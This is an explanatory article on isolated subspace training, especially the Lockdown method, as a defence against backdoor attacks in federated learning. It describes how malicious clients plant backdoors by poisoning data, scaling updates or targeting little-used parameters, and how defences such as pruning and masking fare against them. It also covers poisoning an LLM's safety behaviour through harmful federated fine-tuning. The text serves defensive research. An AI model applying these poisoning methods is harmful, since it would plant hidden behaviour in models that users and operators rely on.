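# Isolated subspace training: confining malicious clients to part of a shared model

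## How one malicious client can change a whole shared model

Isolated subspace training is a defence against sabotage in federated learning. In federated learning, many participants train one shared model by sending updates while their data stay on their own devices. Ordinarily, every participant can change every parameter (adjustable number) in the model, so a malicious one can plant hidden behaviour. Isolated subspace training lets each participant change only some of the parameters and, at the end, deletes those that few participants kept. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known version, Lockdown, in a paper of the same name.

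### A round of federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning as a way to train keyboard and photo models on what people type and photograph on their phones. This data suits the purpose well, but it includes passwords and private messages, so federated learning leaves it on the phones and sends the model to each phone.

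Each phone is a *client*, and the central machine that keeps the shared model is the *server*. In each round the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current parameters. Each chosen client makes a few training passes over its own data, adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors, and sends the result back. The server averages the results into a new shared model, and the next round starts from there. McMahan and colleagues named the averaging rule Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

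$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $w_{t+1}^k$ is the list of parameters that client $k$ returns in round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of clients chosen for the round, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total over the chosen clients. A client with twice the data counts twice. Since a dishonest client could simply exaggerate $n_k$, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, use a variant that gives all $m$ chosen clients the same weight:

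$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k \in S_t} \left( w_{t+1}^k - w_t \right)$$

In words, the new model is the old model plus the average of the clients' changes.

Choosing only some clients for each round is called *client sampling*. McMahan and colleagues did it for efficiency, because adding clients beyond a certain number brought diminishing returns. Sampling also means an attacker can't count on taking part in any particular round.

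Clients' data are rarely similar, because real users write in different languages and photograph different things. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Assigning training examples to clients at random would instead make the data IID, with every client's examples coming from the same distribution. Researchers usually simulate non-IID data by using a Dirichlet distribution to divide the classes of a public dataset unevenly among simulated clients. Smaller values of the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ make the split more uneven, and 0.5 is a common choice.

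### One client among forty

Suppose forty clients take part in every round with equal weight, as in Lockdown's experiments, and one parameter is currently 0.50. Thirty-nine honest clients return it unchanged, and the malicious client returns 0.90. The new value is (39 × 0.50 + 0.90) / 40 = 0.51. The attacker can make a small change like this to every parameter at once, and the network in Lockdown's main tests has about 6.57 million parameters.

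The changes also accumulate over rounds. If the attacker returns 0.90 every round and honest clients leave the parameter unchanged, the remaining gap shrinks by a fortieth each time. The parameter reaches about 0.75 after 40 rounds and just under 0.90 after 200. In practice, honest training pulls the parameter back, and the outcome depends on how strongly. If each honest client moves it 5% of the way back towards 0.50 every round, it settles at about 0.64, a third of the way to the attacker's target. If each moves it halfway back, it settles at 0.52, and the attacker has achieved almost nothing. The attacker therefore does best on parameters that honest data barely affect, and honest training does little to correct the model's response to a trigger that never occurs in honest data.

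Client sampling dilutes a malicious client's influence less than one might expect, because each chosen client carries more weight. With 100 clients and ten chosen per round, a malicious client appears in one round out of ten on average, but its weight in that round is a tenth instead of a hundredth.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) measured this effect in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments. They used the same sampling scheme on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and started from an already trained model. The attack lasted 200 rounds, and a single attacker, sending updates of ordinary size, was selected in roughly twenty of them. By the end, the model assigned 51.5% of the test images carrying the attacker's mark to the class the attacker wanted. After 100 further rounds with only honest clients, the figure had fallen to 17.2%. With four attackers, the two figures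 were 87.0% and 53.2%. Results for a single attacker at the end of the attack ranged from 29.9% to 86.7% across datasets and networks, so one client is enough in some settings but only partly effective in others.

An attacker can make the full change in one round by scaling the update. Sending 16.5 instead of 0.90 in the example above multiplies the change by 40, which cancels the division in the average: (39 × 0.50 + 16.5) / 40 = 0.90. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) used this method in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* to replace the shared model almost entirely. A single attacker, selected in a single round, reached 100% success on the hidden task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants were enough to reach 50% success with this method, compared with 400 when the attacker only tampered with training data.

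### Backdoors and how to measure them

The hidden behaviour in these experiments is a *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor works normally until an input carries a particular mark, the *trigger*, and then gives the output the attacker chose. In the classic example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US traffic signs. They added to the training set copies of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained model, a gap too small to raise suspicion in ordinary testing. They then put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

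Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who ran the whole training process. A malicious client in federated learning runs only its own share of the training, where it can plant the backdoor in two ways. It can poison the data by adding the trigger to some local images and changing their labels, then run the prescribed training program. When every malicious client uses the same trigger, this is the BadNet attack applied to federated learning. The client can instead alter the training itself, for instance by changing the learning rate, adding a term that keeps the update inconspicuous, or scaling the result before sending it. An attacker can also combine the two methods.

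Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, proposed the distributed backdoor attack, a variation on data poisoning for several attackers. Each attacker trains on one piece of the trigger, and the attackers present the pieces together at test time. DBA probably does not deserve its reputation for being stronger than BadNet. The original comparison was between four attackers with one piece each and one attacker with the whole trigger. When Lian and colleagues gave all four attackers the whole trigger, success on CIFAR-10 was 87.0%, against 86.4% for the split version, so the original advantage came from the extra attackers. Splitting did help when the pieces were in the four corners of the image, a layout the original attack did not use.

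Three measures recur in this literature. *Benign accuracy* is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. *Backdoor accuracy* is the share of triggered inputs that the model still assigns to their true class. In Lockdown's tests, the trigger is a yellow plus sign and the target is "horse". A photograph of a plane with the plus sign counts towards ASR if the model classifies it as "horse", towards backdoor accuracy if it classifies it as "plane", and towards neither if it classifies it as "ship". These terms are easy to confuse when comparing papers, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues, among others, use "backdoor accuracy" to mean ASR.

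Huang and colleagues give these figures for CIFAR-10 under FedAvg with no defence. Four of the forty clients are malicious and poison half of their local data, or about 5% of all the training data. The non-IID rows use $\alpha$ = 0.5.

| Setting | Benign accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Backdoor accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID, no poisoning | 91.0 | 1.6 | 88.5 |
| IID, four attackers | 91.0 | 66.1 | 32.9 |
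| Non-IID, no poisoning | 89.0 | 1.7 | 85.9 |
| Non-IID, four attackers | 88.8 | 86.4 | 13.0 |

Accuracy on clean images, in the first column, hardly changes, so testing the model on them would give the server little sign of the attack. Even an unpoisoned model has a nonzero ASR, because any classifier sometimes mistakes another animal for a horse. The attack was more successful here with non-IID data, but the ASR did not rise steadily with skew. At the more extreme skew of $\alpha$ = 0.2 it was 74.8%, lower than at 0.5.

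The server also can't look for the poisoned images, because federated learning is designed to keep them on the client's device. It can examine the updates, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that these leak information about the data behind them. They note that federated systems may therefore use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the clients' combined update, so the server can't tell which client sent what.

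### What the attacker controls and knows

Huang and colleagues sort attackers into three threat models. In the *weak* model, the attacker can put anything into the local data but can't change the training program. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of the device's processor that runs only the designated code, could enforce this restriction. The BadNet and DBA attacks require only control of the local data.

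In the *medium* model, the attacker also controls the training program, so it can scale updates or ignore the server's instructions, but it has no inside information from the server or honest clients. Most of the literature assumes this kind of attacker, which is the natural assumption when a phone's owner is the adversary.

The *strong* model also gives the attacker information about other clients, such as honest clients' updates. In all three models, the attacker cannot interfere with the server's averaging. The medium and strong models allow for attackers who know the defence and design the attack around it, which matters a great deal for Lockdown.

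Neurotoxin, an attack from 2022, writes the backdoor into parameters that honest updates barely change, so that later rounds are less likely to erase it. Huang and colleagues classify it as a strong-model attack because the attacker has to know which parameters the honest updates change. That is reasonable under Lockdown, which sends each client only part of the model. But under plain FedAvg, a client that receives the whole model in two successive rounds can make a fair estimate of those parameters by subtracting one model from the other, so a medium attacker can use Neurotoxin there too.

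### Judging updates, or limiting where they land

Most defences let every client change every parameter, then try to filter out or dampen updates that look wrong. Krum keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. RFA replaces the average with a geometric median, which extreme updates affect less. Robust learning rate (RLR) reverses the step on parameters where too few clients agree on its direction. Norm clipping shrinks any update above a set size. Isolated subspace training instead uses a mask to limit each client in advance to a set of parameters, so that poisoned data can't reach the whole model and the server doesn't have to decide whether an update is honest. The motivation is a finding by Huang and colleagues that a backdoor that can use any part of a federated model becomes statistically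 hard to distinguish from the rest of it.

Filtering works well against crude attacks. When the attackers in tests by Dao and colleagues scaled their updates and struck in a single round, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 99.4% under FedAvg, 0.8% with trimmed mean and 0.0% with norm clipping. Filtering was less reliable against patient attackers who sent updates of ordinary size. With a tenth of the clients malicious and a fixed trigger, ASR was 58.2% under plain FedAvg and rose to 82.6% with trimmed mean and 81.0% with RFA, so two of the standard defences did worse than none. Krum reduced ASR to 5.1%, but it throws away nearly everything the honest clients have learned. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, its benign accuracy on non-IID data was 42.7% even without poisoning, compared with 89.0% for FedAvg.

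The most recent results are somewhat more favorable to filters. With four attackers per hundred clients, Lian and colleagues found that Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates instead of one, cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87.0% to 9.4%, with benign accuracy still at 84.5%. FLAME, which clusters the updates, clips them and adds noise, cut it to 27.7%. Dao and colleagues had measured 84.2% for FLAME, but they used ten attackers per hundred clients and a different implementation, so it is hard to attribute the gap to one cause.

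Attackers do better when they optimise the trigger. The IBA attack searches for a faint pattern that already pushes images towards the target class, then trains the backdoor on that pattern. In tests by Dao and colleagues, it reached 100% ASR under FedAvg and under every filter they tried on CIFAR-10 except RLR, where it reached 60.8%. Part of that success doesn't come from poisoning, so confining clients' updates to part of the model can't prevent it. Before the attackers had sent any malicious updates, optimised patterns of this kind fooled the model on up to 60% of test images by exploiting features it had learned from honest data.

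## Why removing the backdoor after training is hard

If the server can't reliably keep a backdoor out of the shared model, it could try to remove it after training. The usual tool is *pruning*, which sets some of a network's weights to zero so that the units they belong to no longer affect the output. Lockdown grew out of a failed attempt to do this in federated learning. Huang and colleagues' explanation for the failure led them to intervene during training instead.

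### Pruning as a cure

Pruning relies on a conjecture from the BadNets work that a backdoored network uses partly different units for its ordinary task and for the trigger. If that is right, units that are mostly inactive on clean images may serve the trigger. Fine-Pruning, a defence from 2018, runs clean images through the network, removes the least active units of the last convolutional layer one at a time, and stops when accuracy starts to fall. It needs trustworthy clean images, which a federated server usually doesn't have.

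*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) removed that requirement. Its method, channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), uses only the network's weights. A trigger is a small change to the image that has to cause a large change in the output, so some part of the network must react unusually strongly to small changes. The weights alone give an upper bound on how strongly each part can react.

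The parts in question are *channels*. Each layer of a convolutional network applies a set of filters to its input, and the output of one filter is one channel. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, CLP starts from this bound:

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\| \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)})$$

The function $F_k^{(l)}$ maps an image to that channel's output. Its Lipschitz constant, on the left, is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the image that caused it. On the right, $w_k^{(l)}$ is the channel's own weights, and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the spectral norm of an earlier layer, which is the most that layer can stretch any input.

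All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so CLP can ignore the product when comparing them. This leaves one number per channel, $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$, the spectral norm of the channel's own filter. To compute it quickly, Zheng and colleagues approximate the norm by laying the filter out as a matrix with a row for each input channel and a column for each position in the filter. They also include batch normalisation, which usually follows the convolution and rescales each channel.

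CLP then prunes every channel for which

$$\sigma(W_k^{(l)}) > \mu^{(l)} + u\, s^{(l)}$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of these numbers within the layer. The only setting to choose is $u$, which was 3 on CIFAR-10. Suppose a layer has 100 channels, of which 95 score 1.0 and five backdoor channels score 2.0. The mean is 1.05, the standard deviation is about 0.22 and the cut-off is about 1.70, so CLP removes exactly the five.

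Zheng and colleagues tested whether high scores point to the backdoor by running the same images through a poisoned network with and without the trigger and recording how much each channel's output changed. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of those also had abnormally high scores. A defender doesn't have the trigger and so can't make this measurement, but the result supports using the score instead.

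Across seven attacks on centrally trained CIFAR-10 models, CLP cut average ASR from 98.7% to 2.8%. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. The right cut-off depended on the network. Values of $u$ between 3 and 4 suited most of the architectures, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9.

With $u$ = 3, CLP also misses any backdoor spread evenly over a tenth or more of a layer's channels, however large its weights are, because the backdoor inflates the standard deviation used to set the cut-off. If 15 of the 100 channels in the example scored 2.0, the cut-off would rise to about 2.22 and CLP would remove none of them. If they scored 10, the cut-off would be about 12, and CLP would still remove none.

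### The case study behind poison coupling

CLP needs no data and almost no computation, which would suit a federated server. Huang and colleagues tested it on two ResNet-9 networks poisoned with the BadNet attack on CIFAR-10, one trained centrally and the other with FedAvg. CLP removed the backdoor from the centrally trained network. On the FedAvg network, it reduced ASR to about 30% only after heavy pruning, which also lowered benign accuracy by about 35 points.

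They then plotted the channel Lipschitz value that CLP uses and the L2 norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) for every channel in the last convolutional layer of each model. In both plots, the federated model's channels lay within a narrower range than the central model's, with no obvious outliers to prune. Huang and colleagues concluded that backdoor parameters in a federated model tend to be statistically similar to benign ones, and called this the *poison-coupling effect*. They say it makes accurately identifying the poisoned parameters after training "hard, if not impossible". In their conference slides, they go further and call a mechanism during training necessary.

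Two models, one architecture and one pruning method are limited evidence for that conclusion. The pruning result is fairly solid. When CLP removed channels in order of their scores, it ruined the model's ordinary performance before it had removed the backdoor. But the 30% is hard to interpret. A classifier guessing at random among ten classes would have an ASR of 10%, and Zheng and colleagues saw ASR rise to 100% in some models when they pruned nearly everything, because the predictions had become meaningless. Some of the remaining 30% may therefore come from a broken classifier that predicts "horse" too often, with or without a trigger.

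The plots are weaker evidence. CLP's cut-off is measured in standard deviations, so it can work even when the scores fall in a narrow range. If the five backdoor channels in the earlier example scored 1.01 instead of 2.0, CLP would still remove exactly those five. Its success depends on whether the backdoor channels stand apart from their neighbours relative to the spread, and the plots don't identify the backdoor channels. Huang and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could have marked these channels by measuring each channel's response to it, as Zheng and colleagues did. The second plot also adds little to the first. The L2 norm of an ordinary 3 × 3 filter is always between one and three times its spectral norm, so the two plots measure nearly the same thing apart from the batch-normalisation scaling.

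Averaging could also narrow the range without an attacker. If forty clients' weights contain independent random variation, averaging them shrinks that variation by a factor of about 6.3 (the square root of 40). Comparison with a clean model trained with FedAvg would test this, but the case study compares only poisoned models. The narrow range could therefore come from federated training in general, and the backdoor might still be easy to find with a better measurement.

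CLP also fails on models that were not made by averaging clients' updates. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested it on image classifiers built by taking a ready-made network and training only the last few layers. It failed at every cut-off they tried. They found no fixed relation between a channel's Lipschitz bound and its response to the trigger, and the channels involved in the backdoor were more dispersed. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) reports that CLP usually lowered accuracy and ASR together on centrally trained models whose classes had very unequal numbers of examples. Clients' data in federated learning are often uneven too, which alone might explain some of CLP's failures there.

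Pruning in general is less dependable than CLP's original results suggest. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compared sixteen ways of removing backdoors from centrally trained models in 122,236 experiments. Performance varied considerably with the setting, and most of the newer methods were not substantially better overall than two early ones. The paper also notes that a poisoned network's filters don't fall into two distinct clusters, one for the main task and one for the backdoor. Some coupling between the two tasks is therefore probably normal in backdoored networks, and it may be more severe in the federated case.

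### Pruning a federated model with the clients' help

Three years before Lockdown, Wu, Zhu and colleagues pruned federated models after training (*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, 2020). The server had no clean data, so they asked each client either to rank the units of the last convolutional layer by how active they were on its own images or to vote on which units to keep. The server combined the answers and pruned the least used units until accuracy on a small test set began to drop.

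On handwritten digits, with ten clients, pruning brought ASR below 10% in only 5 of 18 cases with ranking and 7 of 18 with voting. Success depended heavily on the attacker's choice of labels. With ranking, pruning cut ASR to 0.4% when the attacker wanted a 9 read as a 1, but left it at 99.9% when the target was a 5. Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to units that serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task. Removing such a unit damages both functions whatever its weights look like, so this is coupling in a more literal sense than Huang and colleagues' plots can show.

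Wu and colleagues then added a second step, which set to zero any weight in the layer that was too many standard deviations from the mean. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the two steps together cut average ASR from 99.7% to 1.9% and lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Further training by the clients reduced the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, with ASR at 6.4%.

So a federated backdoor can be removed after training, at least sometimes, and the slides' word "necessary" is too strong. But Wu and colleagues' attacker amplified its updates to survive the averaging, which may well leave the kind of extreme weights that the second step catches. The BadNet clients in Lockdown's tests send updates of ordinary size. Network size also mattered. On a very small network, removing extreme weights was enough on its own to bring ASR down to 3.2% on average. On a somewhat larger one, it did nothing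 without pruning first. Wu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor there used many spare units, none of which needed an extreme weight. CLP also struggles with a backdoor spread over many channels.

### Where backdoors sit, and what sets malicious updates apart

However, backdoors are spread unevenly through the network. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that the backdoor in a five-layer network depended on a single layer, and *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) also found the effect concentrated in a few layers. This is compatible with poison coupling, because a layer can hold hundreds of thousands of weights, and a server that knows which layer matters still doesn't know which of its weights to delete. But because the backdoor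 is concentrated, a defence that separates parameters by function has a specific set of them to look for.

Other work suggests that how closely malicious parameters resemble honest ones depends partly on which statistics one computes. In *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) accept that poisoned updates look like honest ones in size and direction, and call such updates "poison-coupling". In their method, the server trains each client's model in reverse, to do worse on clean images. With two malicious clients out of six, the backdoored models' errors grew much larger than the honest models' did, probably because backdoor parameters contribute little on clean images, so the reverse training mainly affects the other parameters. The server needs some clean data and must see each client's update, which secure aggregation would prevent.

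Malicious and honest updates separate most clearly in language models. Federated training of these models usually uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, so clients send only the changes to those matrices. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) took the changes from the model's first layer, scaled them to unit length and fed them to a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability that the client is malicious. Scaling leaves only the direction of an update, so an attacker can't evade the probe by sending smaller changes.

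The server then gave suspicious clients less weight in the average. With 30% of clients malicious, Llama 3.1 8B's safety score on harmful requests was 51.7 under FedAvg, compared with 90.8 with no malicious clients. The best version of the probe defence raised the score to 91.9, while the best of seven existing filters reached 61.7. These results are more convincing than the paper's plots of the two groups of updates, which use a projection chosen partly to separate labelled groups.

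This does not refute poison coupling. The malicious clients in these experiments trained on openly harmful conversations, which also push the model in a different direction on ordinary requests, whereas a backdoor attacker trains on mostly normal behaviour plus a trigger. The probe also learned from labelled examples of both kinds of update, and it depends on all clients starting from the same random seed. Each base model needs its own probe, and precision fell over the rounds as the shared model moved away from the one in the probe's training data. Most importantly, Tao and colleagues classified individual updates before averaging, while Huang and colleagues looked for a backdoor in the finished average. A difference that is clear in one client's update can disappear when the server averages it with 39 others.

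The evidence supports a narrower claim than Huang and colleagues make. Simple measures of weight size are a poor guide to where the backdoor is in a federated model, and some units probably serve both the main task and the backdoor. It is still unclear whether federated training causes this, and whether a better method could find the backdoor after training.

### What isolation has to achieve

If coupling is real, the server can't identify the backdoor from the final parameter values and needs other evidence. Isolated subspace training supplies a record of which clients kept which parameters, and Lockdown deletes the parameters that few clients kept. This works only if the backdoor depends on parameters that malicious clients keep and most honest clients don't. Honest clients must also keep similar enough sets of parameters, or the deletion will remove useful parameters along with the backdoor.

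Giving each client less of the model would not achieve this on its own. A quarter of Lockdown's main network is still about 1.6 million parameters, which is more than enough for a backdoor if one layer can carry it. And if the attacker's quarter is the same as everyone else's, the backdoor will be in parameters that the server has good reason to keep.

Huang and colleagues give one example of the separation they want between a backdoor and the honest parameters. In a network trained with Lockdown, filter 86 of the last convolutional layer had conspicuously large weights and contributed more to "horse", the attacker's target, than to any other class. Those weights were in a malicious client's subspace but not in an honest client's. The example shows that this separation can happen, but it comes from a single model whose target class they already knew, so it doesn't show how often it happens.

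## Giving each client a limited set of parameters

Lockdown gives each client a *mask*, a list with a one or a zero for every parameter in the model. The client may train only the parameters marked one, which Huang and colleagues call its *subspace*. The mask's *density* is the fraction of the model's parameters in the subspace, and is 0.25 by default.

### A round of masked training

Before training begins, the server gives the model random starting values $w_0$ and generates a random mask $m_{i,0}$ for each client $i$. At the start of round $t$, it multiplies the current model by each client's mask, entry by entry, and sends the client the result:

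$$w_{i,t,0} = m_{i,t} \odot w_t$$

Parameters outside the mask become zeros, so the client runs a thinned-out network and never sees the values the server holds for the rest.

The client then takes $K$ training steps on its own data. In each step, it computes the gradient, which measures how quickly the error would change as each parameter changed, and multiplies that by the mask too:

$$w_{i,t,k+1} = w_{i,t,k} - \eta\, m_{i,t} \odot \nabla f_i(w_{i,t,k}; \xi)$$

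Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $f_i$ is the client's error on its own data and $\xi$ is a randomly chosen batch of that data. The mask sets the gradient to zero for every parameter outside the subspace, so training on a poisoned image can only change parameters inside it.

The client also adjusts the mask itself, adding a few parameters before the training steps and dropping a few afterwards. At the default settings, this affects at most one parameter in ten thousand per round. It then sends the server its trained parameters and its new mask, $m_{i,t+1}$, and the server averages the changes:

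$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} m_{i,t+1} \odot \left( w_t - w_{i,t,K} \right)$$

$M$ is the total number of clients, 40 in Lockdown's tests. If every mask contained only ones, this would be FedAvg with equal weights.

The mask in the averaging formula protects against clients that ignore the training rules, because the server discards any changes a client returns to parameters outside its mask. The paper gives two versions of this step. The formula above, from the main text, uses the new mask, which the client has just reported, while the algorithm listing uses the old mask, $m_{i,t}$, which the server already had. For honest clients the two are almost identical. A dishonest client could add a parameter to its mask and change that parameter in the same round under the first version, but would have to wait one round under the second. Neither version checks the size or contents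 of the reported mask, so the restriction works only if clients report acceptable masks or the server adds its own check.

Masking also reduces traffic. Huang and colleagues put the total for all forty clients at 0.525 GB per round, compared with 2.10 GB for FedAvg. This is exactly a quarter of FedAvg's total, so it appears to leave out the masks. A full mask at one bit per parameter would make each message about an eighth larger, but a client could send only the few mask entries that changed.

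### What dividing by all the clients does

For example, say five clients, one of them malicious, train a model with eight parameters, and all five start with a mask that switches on parameters 1 to 4. Parameter 4 is 0.10. The four honest clients return it unchanged and the malicious client returns 0.60, so the new value is 0.10 + 0.50/5 = 0.20, just as under FedAvg. Parameters 5 to 8 keep their random starting values in the server's copy, because no client can train them.

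Suppose that in a later round the malicious client has swapped parameter 4 for parameter 7, which no honest client holds. If it raises parameter 7 by 0.50, the server still divides that change by five, so the parameter rises by only 0.10.

Dividing by all the clients is a choice, and other methods do it differently. Bibikar, Vikalo and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Dynamic Sparse Training*, average each parameter $j$ over only the clients that hold it:

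$$w_{t+1}[j] = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, m_i[j]\, w_i[j]}{\sum_i n_i\, m_i[j]}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of training examples client $i$ holds. Their method, FedDST, aims at efficiency, and they found that this rule helped a great deal when clients' data were very uneven. As a defence it would be dangerous. In the example, it would give parameter 7 exactly the value the malicious client chose, in a single round. Lockdown's rule avoids this, but it also slows down honest learning. If ten of forty clients hold a parameter and all move it by the same amount, the shared value moves by a quarter of that amount.

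Dividing by $M$ only delays an attacker. Honest clients don't train parameter 7, so they don't pull it back, and small changes add up over the rounds. In a group of forty clients, four attackers who all hold the parameter would move it 98.5% of the way to their chosen value in 40 rounds. So the masks don't keep the backdoor out of the shared model, and the defence depends on deleting parameters like number 7 at the end.

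### How much of each layer to keep

The simplest way to reach an overall density of 0.25 is to keep a quarter of every layer. Lockdown instead uses the Erdős–Rényi kernel (ERK) rule, which Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, developed for ordinary, centralised training. For a convolutional layer $l$, the density $d_l$ follows

$$d_l \propto \frac{n_{l-1} + n_l + a_l + b_l}{n_{l-1} \times n_l \times a_l \times b_l}$$

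where $n_{l-1}$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of input and output channels and $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the width and height of the filters. For a fully connected layer, the filter dimensions drop out and $n_{l-1}$ and $n_l$ count neurons.

The fraction's denominator is the layer's total number of weights, so the number of weights the layer keeps is proportional to the sum in the numerator. That sum grows much more slowly than the total, so large layers lose the biggest share of their weights. Evci and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both mistakenly describe the fraction as governing the *number* of parameters in a layer. Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2022), in *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*, correctly describe it as a density, meaning the share of weights kept.

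The effect is easiest to see on a real network. The usual layout of ResNet-9 has 6.57 million parameters, the same as Lockdown's test network, so the two are probably the same. Huang and colleagues don't list the layer densities, but applying the formula to this layout gives the following:

| Layer | Weights | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 3 to 64 channels | 1,728 | 100% |
| Convolution, 64 to 128 channels | 73,728 | 100% |
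| Two convolutions, 128 to 128 channels | 147,456 each | 74% |
| Convolution, 128 to 256 channels | 294,912 | 55% |
| Convolution, 256 to 512 channels | 1,179,648 | 27% |
| Two convolutions, 512 to 512 channels | 2,359,296 each | 18% |
| Final classifier, 512 to 10 classes | 5,120 | 100% |

For the three smallest layers, the formula gives a density above 1, so they stay whole and the other layers make up the difference.

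ERK makes the model much more accurate than a uniform density does. When Huang and colleagues replaced ERK with a uniform density, benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 81.7% with IID data and from 86.1% to 75.5% with non-IID data. ASR also fell, from 7.1% to 5.7% with IID data and from 3.4% to 3.1% with non-IID data, although they write that it increased slightly. These tests therefore support using ERK to keep the model useful, but give no sign that it improves security.

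*Achieving Personalized Federated Learning with Sparse Local Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the same lead author, reported a similar gap. It introduced FedSpa, which gives each client a masked model suited to its own data. On CIFAR-100, a version of the image set with a hundred classes, accuracy with IID data was 41.5% with ERK and 33.0% with uniform density. However, the uniform version needed about a third fewer operations, because ERK keeps more of the early layers, which process the largest images.

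ERK's advantage over uniform density was much smaller in centralised training. Evci and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a fixed random mask that switched off 80% of the weights. Accuracy was 72.1% with ERK and 70.6% with uniform density. One likely reason is that their uniform version kept every weight in the first layer. In a small network, the first layer and the classifier have few weights to spare, and much of ERK's advantage may come from leaving them unmasked.

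Leaving layers whole has a drawback that Huang and colleagues don't discuss. If the densities above are right, every client, including the malicious ones, can write to all of the first two convolutions and the classifier. The masks there also hardly change during training, since one ten-thousandth of the classifier's weights is about half a weight per round. Lockdown therefore provides almost no isolation in these layers. This may not matter against an attacker who trains on poisoned images without controlling where the backdoor forms. But since Zhuang and colleagues found that a backdoor can depend on a single layer, an attacker might try to concentrate one in the layers that every client shares.

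### How much masking is enough

By default, each client in Lockdown keeps one quarter of the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues list this setting as "overall sparsity" 0.25, but *sparsity* normally means the share of parameters switched off, as Evci and colleagues and the FedSpa paper define it. Under that definition, 0.25 would mean that each client keeps three quarters. The Lockdown paper's appendix does use the normal definition, and its results for sparsity 0.75, which leaves 1.65 million parameters, are identical to those for the default setting.

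The difference matters to anyone trying to reproduce the defence. These are the appendix results on CIFAR-10, with four BadNet attackers among the forty clients:

| Share switched off | IID benign accuracy (%) | IID ASR (%) | Non-IID benign accuracy (%) | Non-IID ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0 | 68.4 | 89.1 | 70.3 |
| 0.2 | 90.9 | 61.1 | 88.4 | 52.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 10.9 | 87.1 | 14.1 |
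| 0.75 (default) | 90.1 | 7.1 | 86.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 88.3 | 3.0 | 85.0 | 2.9 |

If someone switched off a quarter of the parameters by mistake, the result would be close to the second row, where the attack still works more than half the time.

Nearly all the protection appears as the share of parameters switched off rises from 20% to 50%. Under the ERK formula, switching off 20% removes weights from only the two largest layers of the standard ResNet-9, which keep 72% of theirs. At 50%, the three largest layers lose weights, and the two largest keep 40%. So masking a few large layers near the end of the network seems to be enough against this attack. This fits Huang and colleagues' example of filter 86, which was in the last convolutional layer.

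Small differences in the table may mean little. With nothing switched off, Lockdown is practically the same as FedAvg, yet its non-IID ASR is 70.3% in this table, while FedAvg's is 86.4% in the main tests. If such similar set-ups can differ by 16 points, the improvement from 7.1% to 3.0% in the last two IID rows could easily be chance. The drop from 61.1% to 10.9% is much harder to explain by chance.

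Lockdown's accuracy falls only slightly as masking increases, by 2.7 points with IID data and 4.1 with non-IID data over the whole range. FedSpa's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with IID data fell much more, from 51.5% with 20% of the parameters switched off to 32.0% with 80% off. CIFAR-100 is harder, but FedSpa also changed its masks far more aggressively, at first replacing half of each client's active parameters in a round. Clients whose masks differ a lot share fewer parameters and so learn less from one another. Lockdown probably avoids much of this loss because its masks change very slowly.

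### One shared mask or many separate ones

By default, the Lockdown server uses the same random seed for every client, so they all start with the same mask, which selects a random quarter of the model to train. A reader could easily conclude that each client gets its own random mask, because the paper's abstract refers to "randomness" in setting up the isolated subspaces, and its opening diagram shows a malicious client and an honest one with different sets of parameters.

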